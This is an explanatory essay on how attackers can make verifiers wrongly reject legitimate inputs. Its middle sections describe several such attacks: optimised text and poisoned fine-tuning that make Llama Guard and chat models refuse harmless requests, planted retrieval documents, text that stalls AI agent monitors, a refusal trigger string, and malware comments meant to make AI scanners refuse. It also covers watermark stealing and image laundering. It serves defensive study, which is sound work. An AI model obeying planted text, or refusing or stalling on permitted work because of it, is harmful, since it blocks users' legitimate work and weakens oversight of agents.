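Nelson and colleagues tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact. It trains a small filter with and without each new message, compares the two versions on mail whose labels are known, and discards the message if it causes too many extra errors. On a test set of 50 messages, each dictionary attack email made the filter accept at least 6.8 fewer legitimate messages on average, while ordinary spam made it accept at most 4.4 fewer. With a threshold between those values, the defence discarded every attack email and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages.

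The defence does poorly against the focused attack because the damage appears only when the target message arrives. In the later tests, it removed 25 percent of the attack emails even when the attacker knew every word of the target. The filter still blocked 66 percent of the targets, down from 86 percent without the defence. The defence also made training about a hundred times slower and discarded about 3 percent of the honest mail in the training data.

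A second defence adjusts the thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. The defence trains the filter on half of the available mail and uses the scores of the other half to choose new thresholds. In a preliminary test, the filter never blocked legitimate mail as spam and labelled only a moderate amount of it "unsure". But it also labelled nearly all spam "unsure", even when attack mail made up just 1 percent of the inbox. The user would get the legitimate mail back but have to sort most of the spam by hand.

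### Attacking the safety filters of language models

An attacker can also cause false rejections by adding text to a request. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on Llama Guard, a series of models that label conversations as safe or unsafe, and on chat models that refuse harmful requests themselves. They considered four kinds of attacker:

- someone who can insert text into a user's requests and knows the filter's internal parameters;
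- someone who can insert text but can only query the system and see its responses;
- someone who can corrupt the examples on which a developer fine-tunes the model, meaning the extra training that adapts it to a task;
- someone who can corrupt those examples and insert text, and so can train the model to refuse only requests that contain a chosen trigger sentence.

For the attackers who insert text, a computer searches for wording that minimises a loss:

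Loss = R + a · length² + b · similarity

R, averaged over a sample of requests, is low when the filter rejects harmless requests that contain the inserted text. The second term favours short text. The third favours text whose meaning is far from that of an openly harmful request, so that someone who glances at it is less likely to be suspicious. The constants a and b set how much these two terms count. In one comparison with an existing method, the search cut the average length from 179 to 40 characters.

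The inserted text has to work on questions the attacker has never seen, so Zhang and colleagues tested it on general questions, programming, mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. Adding about 30 characters of English words to the end of harmless requests made Llama Guard 3 reject 97.4 percent of them. The attack worked best on short requests.

Later versions of Llama Guard were easier to attack than the first one, as these false rejection rates show.

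| Inserted text | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 96.3% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| At the start | 68.0% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| At a random position | 53.5% | 79.6% | 83.5% |
| At the end, no listed toxic words | 81.3% | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| At a random position, no listed toxic words | 39.3% | 64.8% | 81.8% |

Zhang and colleagues report an average increase of about 20 percentage points between the first version and the third. Most of the increase comes from the harder settings, since an unrestricted attack at the end of the request already worked almost every time on the first version. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have paid too little attention to false rejections. The newer filters may instead be more sensitive to traces of harmful content, which would help them catch disguised harmful requests but also make them easier to trigger. The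 results don't show which explanation is correct.

These verdicts may not all be false rejections. Some of the inserted text is nonsense that contains an alarming or offensive word, which could reasonably trigger a filter, though a person would probably still see an ordinary question followed by gibberish. The rows without listed toxic words are the better test, and in those rows Llama Guard 3 still rejected 97.6 percent of requests when the text came at the end.

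### Less access and stronger models

Attackers without access to Llama Guard 3's parameters made it block 85 percent of harmless requests when the attack text came at the end and 51 percent when it came at a random position. GPT-3.5 refused up to 53 percent of harmless requests, while GPT-4o refused fewer than 16 percent. Text that Zhang and colleagues had optimised against Llama Guard 3 also worked on 66 percent of requests to Llama Guard 2, a close relative, but on 0.7 percent of requests to GPT-4o.

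The researchers suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons about the request, which makes meaningless text less distracting. This explanation is doubtful, since GPT-4o is not one of OpenAI's dedicated reasoning models. The researchers also had to use the weaker version of the attack on GPT-4o because they couldn't use its parameters. They could use those of Vicuna, a chat model, which refused 99.9 percent of requests when the attack text was added at the end. GPT-4o might do worse against an attacker with access to its parameters.

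Corrupted fine-tuning showed a similar pattern. After training on 10 examples in which the model refused a harmless request, GPT-3.5 refused 57 percent of harmless requests and GPT-4o refused 2 percent. Using 20 examples and a trigger sentence raised these rates to 78 percent for GPT-3.5 and 12.5 percent for GPT-4o. The trigger was a polite, ordinary instruction, so a user who found it in a request would have little reason to remove it.

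### Defences that weaken the filter

Zhang and colleagues then tried two defences that other researchers had designed against jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into producing harmful content. Random perturbation randomly changes parts of the request to try to break up the attacker's text, which often depends on exact wording. The other defence adds a protective prompt that a computer has optimised to counteract the attack.

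Both defenses made the attack less successful, although it apparently still worked on at least 40 percent of requests. Even with no attack, the protective prompt and one form of random perturbation cut the filter's detection rate for harmful requests to below 30 percent and made it wrongly reject more than 10 percent of harmless ones.

These defences were designed to stop false acceptances, so a method designed to prevent false rejections might do better. However, the spam filter's adjustable thresholds had a similar drawback, because they protected legitimate mail by making the filter unable to classify spam decisively.

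### Refusals in ordinary use

A low refusal rate on ordinary traffic is weak evidence that a filter can withstand an attack. Zhang and colleagues designed their attack to make a filter reject harmless requests it had previously accepted, so testing the filter on the unaltered requests would have found few or no problems.

Developers can look for harder cases automatically. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) describes a search for harmless instructions that language models refuse. The search includes prompting a model to add sensitive words to an instruction, keep it harmless, and explain why it is harmless. The model's explanation is a useful start, but a person should check it, as with reworded claims.

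Averages over all traffic can also hide large effects on a few users. The news article *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (2026) reports that the model Claude Fable 5 refused harmless requests. It also quotes an estimate by Anthropic, Claude's developer, that a different safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. This is not a refusal rate for harmless requests, but if all the affected traffic came from those organisations and they were of average size, the safeguard would affect at least 30 percent of their traffic. An attack that blocked one company's requests would be just as hard to see in an overall average.

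### Getting text into someone else's request

To block another person's request, the attacker has to get text into it. Zhang and colleagues focus on prompt templates, the standard instructions that an application adds to whatever the user types. An attacker might alter a template through a software flaw or persuade people to copy a corrupted one from a website. They found 46 recorded vulnerabilities in AnythingLLM, a program for building language model applications, and most involved improper access to files. When they added their text to the template of an application built with AnythingLLM, Llama Guard 3 blocked almost every request.

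This route seems practical but not especially attractive to an attacker, because someone who can change files on a victim's computer can usually do more damage than blocking requests to a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues reply that the attack is harder to notice than shutting the program down. The victim can end it by deleting the text from the template, but must first suspect the template.

Systems that search for documents are easier to attack, and the same is true of fact-checkers that do so. Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, planted documents in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Each document included a target question, so that a search for that question would find the document, and a harmful request, so that the language model would refuse to reply. The model would be right to refuse the harmful request, but it treated that request as the user's question.

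The attacker needed no knowledge of the search software and planted at most one document per question. The table shows the attack's success rate on three sets of questions, counting only questions that the system had answered before the attack.

| Language model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 69% | 45% |
| Gemini | 91% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 25% | 25% |

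Some of these successes may be abstentions, because the attacker's goal included replies such as "I don't know". This seems most likely for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Even without an attack, the system failed to answer 43 percent of those questions, compared with 13 percent of the others. A planted document that displaced one of the necessary sources could leave the model unable to answer, without triggering its safety training.

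Some attacks are designed to make the model abstain. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) studies planted text that produces an evasive reply instead of an open refusal. One method it tests tells the model to acknowledge the question, stress that the sources conflict and warn about possible misuse, without giving a definite answer. A user who gets a refusal knows that something has gone wrong, but might take an evasive reply as a fair account of the evidence.

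Planted text can also stall a monitor. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on monitors that check each action of an AI agent, a system that uses software and websites to carry out tasks. The planted text imitated the structure of a safety analysis, and the monitors continued it, producing 13 to 63 times as much text as usual. The researchers developed the attack on one small model, but it also worked on eight others, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

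A slow verdict can lead to a false rejection if the operator limits the length of the analysis. The system then needs a rule for actions that the monitor has not finished checking. Allowing them lets harmful actions through, while blocking them stops legitimate work. More capable models sometimes produced longer analyses because they followed the planted structure more closely. GPT-4o's resistance to short, meaningless text may therefore be a poor predictor of how strong models handle fluent text.

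### Planted refusals outside the laboratory

Until 2026, an attacker could make Claude refuse without searching for the right words. Anthropic had published a test string that triggered a refusal so that developers could check how their software handled one. Frichette explains in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that anyone could plant the string to block other people's use of the model. For *Blocking Claude*, the blogger aphyr put the string on web pages and found that Claude ended conversations in which it read those pages, but only if the string was formatted as code. Frichette reports that Anthropic had fixed the problem by May 2026.

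*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026) describes an accidental case in which scheduled tasks stopped without an error message after Claude read the string in material from the web. The failures looked like timeouts or programming mistakes, and removing a task that involved Wikipedia did not help. This is only one user's account, but it illustrates how hard a false rejection can be to diagnose when the software doesn't report it. Olejnik points out that the same kind of string in a design document or bug report could end an automated audit before it checked anything.

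Malware authors have tried to provoke refusals too. In September 2026, the security company ESET described a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a request for help building a nuclear weapon, written in a comment, which has no effect when the program runs. ESET believes the group wanted an AI scanner to refuse the request and stop before it reached the malicious code. In *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, Schneier (2026) describes a similar case involving text about nuclear and biological weapons.

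Here the attacker uses a false rejection to seek a false acceptance. The scanner refuses a defender's legitimate request, and the attacker hopes the malware will then pass unexamined. Neither report establishes that the trick worked. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI analysis and found that the best techniques succeeded in about 35 percent of test runs. That figure includes tricks that don't aim for a refusal, such as a comment in one sample describing the program as only a prime number generator.

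The security company Zscaler advises operators to escalate any file that a scanner refuses to analyse and never to treat the refusal as clearance. This closes the gap that the malware authors hoped to use, but an attacker could exploit the policy by slipping a similar comment into a rival's harmless open-source project. The scanner's refusal would then send the safe program to a human reviewer or delay its release.

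Fetterman recommends building scanners that treat any text inside a file as evidence and never as an instruction. A scanner that did this reliably would resist the trick whether the file was malicious or harmless. But ESET notes that current language models can't reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from the material they should examine.

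## Making authentic text and images look machine-made

A detector of AI-generated content is a verifier, although the claim it checks usually goes unstated. A student who hands in an essay implicitly claims that a person wrote it, and a witness who posts a photograph implicitly claims that a camera took it. The detector falsely rejects such a claim if it labels a human-written essay or a genuine photograph as machine-made.

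An attacker might want a detector to label authentic work as machine-made to get a student accused of cheating or to discredit a damaging photograph. An attacker might also want to blame an AI company for an offensive text, but that doesn't require a detector to reject anything a person wrote.

### Counting green words

Some detectors look for a watermark, a hidden pattern that an AI company puts into its model's choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed the design that many later attacks target. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, the watermarking software takes three steps:

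1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to set a random number generator.
2. It uses the generator to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It raises the score of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would.

If only one word makes sense, such as "Obama" after "Barack", the higher score makes little difference. If several words would do, it favours the green ones. The lists change with the preceding token, so a reader sees no pattern, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. The detector then computes a z-score:

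z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green tokens, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is how many more green tokens the text has than expected by chance, and the denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation.

Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green. A person who doesn't know which tokens are green would use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A text with 107 has a z-score of about 1, which is unremarkable. With a threshold of 4, the detector flags only texts with at least 129 green tokens, and a human text should reach that by chance about 3 times in 100,000. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' tests, watermarked texts of this length averaged 159.5 green tokens, a z-score of 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4 percent of them.

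The low false rejection rate depends on tokens being green independently of one another. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person who writes the full name thirty times gets thirty green tokens from one random assignment. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting a repeated pair only once. Even so, the z-score is an approximation, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the test flags more unmarked text than its nominal false positive rate suggests.

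### Stealing the pattern

An attacker can learn which words a watermark favours without having the key. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, queried a small watermarked model a million times and recorded which words followed each of 181 common English words. They then built a tool that shows a human writer which words the watermark probably favours at each point.

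The texts people wrote this way cut the detector's AUROC from 99.8 to 1.3 percent. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one, so guessing gives 50 percent. At 1.3 percent, the detector almost always rated the human texts as more machine-like than the machine texts.

In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) automated the process and made it cheaper. They collected 30,000 responses from a watermarked model, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices at the time, and had an unmarked model answer the same prompts. For each word and each set of preceding words, they divided the word's frequency in the watermarked text by its frequency in the unmarked text. A ratio below 1 scores 0, and higher ratios score half their value, up to 1. If a word follows a certain phrase 6 percent of the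 time in watermarked text and 4 percent in unmarked text, the ratio is 1.5 and the score is 0.75. The attacker's own model then favours words in proportion to their scores.

The main target was a scheme that other researchers had considered safe because its lists depend on several tokens at once. With Mistral-7B as the attacker's model, 80 to 86 percent of its answers to ordinary writing prompts were both well written and detected as watermarked. The detector's threshold allowed at most one false rejection per 1,000 ordinary texts. About 10,000 responses would have been enough for similar results. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) describes a later method that needed only 2,000 responses to match an earlier stealing attack that used 10,000.

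Other attacks train a model to imitate the watermark without working out its rules. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an open model on watermarked text, measured how its word preferences had shifted, and added that shift to an unmarked model's preferences. It reports that this also works on watermarks that change only how the model samples words, but *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that DITTO succeeded only 3.5 to 7.5 percent of the time on one such watermark.

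Huang and colleagues' attack is trained on 100 pairs of texts, each an original and a watermarked paraphrase, without querying the detector. Using a model with 4 billion parameters, it succeeded on 36 to 62 percent of texts across six watermarking schemes. The 62 percent result may be fragile, since training on 200 pairs cut success on that scheme to 25 percent.

### Forged machine text and flagged human text

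Most of these results involve machine-written text attributed to the wrong model, not true claims of human authorship being rejected. If Mistral writes an essay with another model's watermark, a detector that labels it machine-made is right, but it names the wrong model and so harms the company that makes that model. *MarkSec* (2026), a comparison of attacks on watermarks, therefore classifies spoofing as false attribution.

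Adding a watermark to an existing human text comes closer to making authentic text look machine-made. Jovanović and colleagues had a paraphrasing model reword unmarked texts while favouring the stolen green words. At least 74 percent of the rewrites then tested as watermarked. But a machine chose the new wording, so a verifier should no longer accept the rewrite as human writing. To harm the original writer, the attacker would have to pass off the rewrite as that person's own work. Huang and colleagues' tests are less applicable to human victims, because a language model wrote even the "human-like" originals.

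In Sadasivan and colleagues' watermark attack, a person chose every word, so the detector falsely rejected human-written text. However, that person was cooperating with the attack by consulting a list of green words, which an innocent writer would not do.

Two of their other attacks do work against an innocent writer. The first targets a detector that keeps a database of everything a model has written and flags any text that closely resembles an entry. A teacher who wants to accuse a student asks the model to paraphrase the student's essay. The paraphrase is added to the database, so the detector flags the original essay. This attack worked every time, and it required no changes to the essay and no access to the database. It is similar to planting documents where a fact-checker searches, except that the detection system itself stores the planted text.

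In the second attack, Sadasivan and colleagues took the human-written passage that a detector scored as most machine-like and put it in front of other human-written passages. The combined text was still entirely human-written, but most of the detectors they tested became much worse at telling human and machine text apart. A malicious co-author could do the same to a joint report.

Companies may be able to recognise forged watermarks. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes statistical tests that distinguish spoofed text from text produced with the real key. The tests rely on traces left by the attacks available at the time. They protect the company from false attribution but would not help the student, whose essay contains no forgery.

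### Claude's watermark

Watermarks are now widely used. Anthropic adopted one for its Claude models in August 2026 to comply with the European Union's AI Act, and its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for nearly every current and older model. The watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the watermark's key changes only the source of randomness used to choose between suitable words, so the model doesn't favour particular words overall.

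None of the attacks above was tested on Claude's watermark, and outsiders have had trouble even confirming it exists. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, applied a published test to a marked Claude model in ten configurations and never detected the watermark. A redesigned test found a pattern in the marked model that two unmarked Claude models lacked, but the planned analysis was inconclusive because the model refused some prompts more often than others. An unmarked model from another company also showed a pattern of similar size. Stealing a watermark takes far more information than detecting one, so the difficulty of detecting Claude's is some reassurance, though less so against attacks like DITTO, which don't require the attacker to know how the watermark works.

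Anthropic gives access to its detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational bodies. This prevents attackers without access from checking whether a forgery works, but under the current rules it also prevents ordinary writers from checking an accusation. Stellman (2026) raises this problem in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

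An attacker may be able to make a person's writing look machine-made without forging anything. A translation by Claude carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word, even if a person wrote the original. Someone could have Claude translate a rival's speech, submit the translation to a fact-checker and present the positive result as proof that a machine wrote the speech. The detector would be correct about the translation, but its result wouldn't apply to the original. Proofreading carries less risk because, according to Anthropic, a few corrections may leave too little of a pattern to detect. Anthropic also warns that a watermark can't show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it.

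### Plain English as a shortcut

Detectors without a key have to judge from the style of the writing, and they can reject human text with no attacker involved. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven popular detectors on essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost perfect on the American essays. Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives the figures for the 91 TOEFL essays:

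- The average false rejection rate was 61.2 percent.
- All seven detectors flagged 18 of the essays.
- At least one detector flagged 89 of them.

The detectors used low perplexity, or predictable wording, as a shortcut for identifying machine text. Machine text tends to have low perplexity, but so does writing by people with a limited English vocabulary. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

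Liang and colleagues then changed the essays' wording to test this explanation. The detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after ChatGPT made them sound more like a native speaker's, and flagged the American essays more often after ChatGPT simplified them. ChatGPT edited both sets, so its involvement alone can't explain the opposite results. An editor who replaced a writer's unusual words with common ones by hand might therefore get a wholly human essay flagged, although the study did not try this.

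The essays came from only two sources, and the detectors date from 2023, so the 61 percent figure is a poor guide to current products. The underlying difficulty is more general. Sadasivan and colleagues express it using total variation distance, or TV, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of texts. It is 0 if people and machines write identically and 1 if their texts never overlap. For any detector,

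detection rate − false rejection rate ≤ TV

and

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.5, a detector that flags only 1 percent of human texts can catch at most 51 percent of machine texts, and its AUROC can't exceed 87.5 percent. The theorem also applies to the writing of a single person or group. If people who write plainly produce text closer to a machine's than other people do, a detector has to either miss more machine text or wrongly flag more of those writers' texts.

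Sadasivan and colleagues argue that the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text will shrink as models improve, but their evidence comes from small artificial examples and versions of GPT-2. Models trained to chat may keep a recognisable style. Watermarking is designed to increase TV, so it can have a much lower false rejection rate than a detector that relies on style.

### Passing a photograph through a generator

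Image detectors look for traces that image generators leave behind, so an attacker can add those traces to a real photograph. Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024), in *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, studied "image laundering" with Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator. The program normally compresses a picture into a list of numbers, adds noise, gradually removes the noise and expands the result into a new picture. A setting called strength controls how much the picture changes. At zero strength, the program only compresses and expands the photograph, so the result looks almost identical to the original.

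Mandelli and colleagues passed about 1,000 photographs of faces through four versions of Stable Diffusion, a process called laundering. A detector trained on real and fully synthetic faces, but no laundered ones, classed the great majority of the laundered photographs as synthetic. The detector scores 800 small patches of a picture and averages the scores of the 600 that look most synthetic. Laundering also removed the faint traces that investigators use to identify a photograph's camera model.

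Whether these verdicts are false rejections depends on the claim. Mandelli and colleagues count a laundered picture as synthetic because a generator produced its pixels, so the detector's verdict is correct if the claim is that the file came straight from a camera. But the scene is real, and a viewer who concludes that the event never happened is wrong. The researchers worry most that someone could launder photographs of child abuse so that investigators dismiss them as artificial and don't look for the victim.

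They propose a second detector that examines every picture the first one flags as synthetic and separates laundered photographs from fully generated images. This works because laundered photographs keep a frequency pattern much like an ordinary photograph's, apart from telltale peaks. The method withstood compression and resizing, but they tested only pictures laundered at zero strength, so an attacker who allowed slight changes might still get past it.

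Ordinary editing can also make an authentic image look machine-made. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes an American commentator who posted a picture of the aftermath of Hamas's 7 October 2023 attack on Israel. The commentator had sharpened the low-resolution original with an upscaling program, which made it look synthetic, and people online called it an AI-generated fake.

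### Writing "fake" on a real photograph

Some newer detectors are vision-language models, which take in both images and text and can explain their verdicts. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection*, attacked them by printing a few words at the top of an image. An invented file path containing the word "fake" was the most effective text for making real photographs look fake. A camera still took these photographs, so labeling them fake is a clear false rejection.

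Lee and colleagues report the two directions separately. The table gives attack success rates on one of their two datasets, with two random words as a comparison.

| Detector | Real called fake, random words | Real called fake, file path | Fake called real, file path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9% | 97.4% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 79.5% | 17.4% |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | 24.6% | 99.2% | 22.2% |
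| BusterX++, reasoning | 19.1% | 99.3% | 34.8% |
| Veritas++ | 1.8% | 30.2% | 50.9% |
| Ivy-xDetector | 0.2% | 9.6% | 56.6% |

Without an attack, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 accepted at least 97 percent of the real photographs and more than half of the fakes. A few printed words made them reject most of the real photographs. In an example Lee and colleagues give, a model treated a path implying AI generation as evidence but dismissed one claiming authenticity as an attempt to mislead. Distrusting claims of authenticity is sensible against forgers, but accepting claims of AI generation lets an attacker get a real picture rejected.

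Veritas++ and Ivy-xDetector, two specialised detectors of generated images, showed the opposite pattern. BusterX++ is also specialised, however, so specialisation alone doesn't protect real photographs. Asking a model to reason before answering usually made the attacks more successful.

A person can easily see the printed words and crop them out, so the attack is most useful when a website removes images automatically or when the attacker shares only the verdict.

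### The liar's dividend

A person caught in a true scandal can benefit from calling the evidence fake, a gain known as the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on whether politicians gain support this way. The experiments tested two forms of the strategy, in which the politician either stresses how hard it is to know what is true or presents the story as an attack by opponents to rally core supporters.

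Politicians who falsely called evidence of their wrongdoing fake kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent, and the tactic worked on voters of different parties. It helped against written reports but was less successful against video, according to Williamson's summary of the research, *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*. People may have found video harder to dismiss because they could watch it. Video could lose that advantage as convincing fakes become familiar, and the experiments predate the current generation of video tools.

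The politicians in these experiments offered no evidence for their denials. A detector's verdict would give the same denial apparently neutral support, and laundering a copy of the footage is one way to obtain that verdict. None of the experiments measured how much the verdict would add. Schiff and colleagues found that a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain, so a fact-checker who trusted a detector's wrong verdict might fail to provide the best remedy.

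### Signed records of origin

A verifier can check a file's provenance record instead of judging the file by its appearance. Under an industry standard called C2PA, a camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed record of where the file came from, called a Content Credential. A valid signature from a camera is strong evidence that a photograph is authentic, even if a detector flags it, and an attacker can't produce a valid signature without the signing key.

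A credential protects only the files that have it. Anthropic warns that taking a screenshot, converting a file or saving it again can remove the credential, so an attacker can easily circulate a copy without it. Many genuine photographs never had one. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but adoption remained uneven. A website that treated a missing credential as a sign of fakery would reject all these photographs even without an attack.

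Valid credentials can also mislead. Claude attaches one to each image file it produces, including conversions of files that people supply. Someone could have Claude convert a real photograph, then circulate the result with an authentic label showing that an AI system had processed it. A viewer would need the original file, or a record of the earlier steps, to learn that the picture was taken with a camera.

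For photographs without a record, *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) proposes certifying real images instead of detecting fakes. The method tries to reproduce an image with a generator and computes an "authenticity index" from the result. It sets the certification threshold above the scores that generated images reach, including some images that an attacker has selected or adjusted. A photograph that scores below the threshold is not certified, which a careful operator would treat as an abstention. An attacker could still try to lower a real photograph's score, but if this worked, the photograph would be left unverified, not labeled fake.

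## Automated graders that reject correct answers

Developers train many language models on questions whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. A grader marks each answer, and the marks determine how training changes the model. A false rejection therefore makes the model less likely to give correct answers of that kind again.

### How marks become training

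Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question, often eight. The grader gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the training software calculates the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

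Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If only one of eight answers earns a reward, its advantage is about 2.6. If six earn a reward, each of those six has an advantage of about 0.6. A rare success therefore changes the model more than a common one. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

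A rule-based grader compares the final answer with a reference answer using fixed rules, or runs a program against a set of tests. A model-based grader is either a language model that judges whether the answer is correct or a reward model whose score developers convert into a pass or a fail. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical error for each type. A rule-based grader may reject 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3, while a language model may accept a wrong answer because of superficial cues.

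Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found that this pattern usually holds. The table shows error rates from two other studies. Cai and colleagues tested two graders on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) tested two reward models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
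|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Reward model based on Llama 3.1 | 21.6% | 32.4% |
| AceMath-7B, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% |

AceMath is a model-based grader, but it rejects far more correct answers than the rule-based grader does. El Mansouri and colleagues measured its error rates on about 1,500 solutions, half of which they had made wrong by changing numbers. A model in training makes different mistakes and words its correct answers differently, so AceMath's error rates during training could be higher or lower.

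### Correct answers in the wrong form

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based grader, rejected about 226,000 of the answers that were in the required format. Two other language models rechecked these and agreed that 38.5 percent were correct. The researchers read 200 of those answers and found one that was wrong.

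The 38.5 percent is the share of rejections that were mistaken, not the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct answers that were rejected. The model wrote about a million answers, so Prime Verifier accepted at most about 774,000. Its 87,000 mistaken rejections are therefore at least roughly 10 percent of the correct answers, similar to the rate for the rule-based grader in the table.

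The most common cause of these rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, which fixed rules handle badly. Formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an inequality where the reference uses an interval, were the next most common causes. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics graders accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Spaces and punctuation caused 93 percent of one configuration's failures.

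On average, rule-based graders accept 86 to 93 percent of correct mathematics answers, but only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers to general science questions. Programming tests can also be too strict. When developers had language models write extra tests to catch faulty programs, 61.9 percent of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

### The gap between right and wrong answers

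The two error rates together determine how much a grader teaches. Let a be the false acceptance rate, r the false rejection rate and p the share of the model's answers that are correct. A correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability a, so the average reward is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − r)p

The first a on the right is a bonus that right and wrong answers share, and it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group average. What remains is the gap between the average reward for a right answer and for a wrong one:

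(1 − r) − a = 1 − a − r

For the language model in the table, the gap is 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502. For AceMath, it is 1 − 0.020 − 0.392 = 0.588. By this measure AceMath is the better grader, even though it rejects about two in five correct answers. The formula gives the two error rates equal weight, so one more percentage point of either reduces the gap by the same amount.

El Mansouri and colleagues proved that in a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, random grading errors multiply the average training update by exactly this gap. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model of ordinary GRPO and found that correct answers take over if the gap is positive, wrong answers take over if it is negative, and nothing changes on average if it is zero. Their experiments on Python programming showed the same reversal at zero.

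The two studies disagree about how random grading errors affect final accuracy. Rad and colleagues predict that the errors slow learning without lowering final accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues predict lower final accuracy, because their analysis includes a common penalty for moving too far from the original model. Errors weaken the reward signal, so the penalty keeps the model closer to the original, however long training lasts.

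### Rare successes on hard problems

AceMath's false rejections can still do harm despite its larger gap. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 20 attempts and writes answers in groups of eight. A perfect grader would reward a correct answer in 34 percent of groups, but one with AceMath's error rates would do so in only 22 percent. In many of the lost groups, the one correct answer would have had a large advantage. Instead, all eight answers get a zero and the model learns nothing from them.

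A lenient grader instead rewards too many wrong answers on such questions. With the error rates of the language model in the table, 88 percent of rewards would go to wrong answers, compared with 38 percent under AceMath's rates. Correct answers would still earn rewards more often than wrong ones, but the model being trained would need many more groups to learn the difference.

These calculations assume that the false rejection rate is the same for every problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a grader that works without reference answers. The grader rejected 49.0 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 percent of correct answers to the easiest quarter. An average over all problems would greatly understate its false rejection rate on the hardest ones, where the model has the most to learn.

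Xu and colleagues found that, early in training, Prime Verifier marked half of the questions as having no correct answer among their eight answers, when the true share was 35 percent. They then trained a small model, TinyV, to recheck each rejected answer. Using it raised average scores on four benchmarks by 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for another.

Most of that improvement came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from hard-to-grade answers. The average gain on the other three was only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. They also chose training questions on which Prime Verifier was known to reject correct answers, so the gains would probably be smaller with a typical training set. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) instead supplements the pass-or-fail mark with a reward model's finer score, because rule-based graders give too little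 credit to alternative and partly correct answers.

### The case that false acceptances are worse

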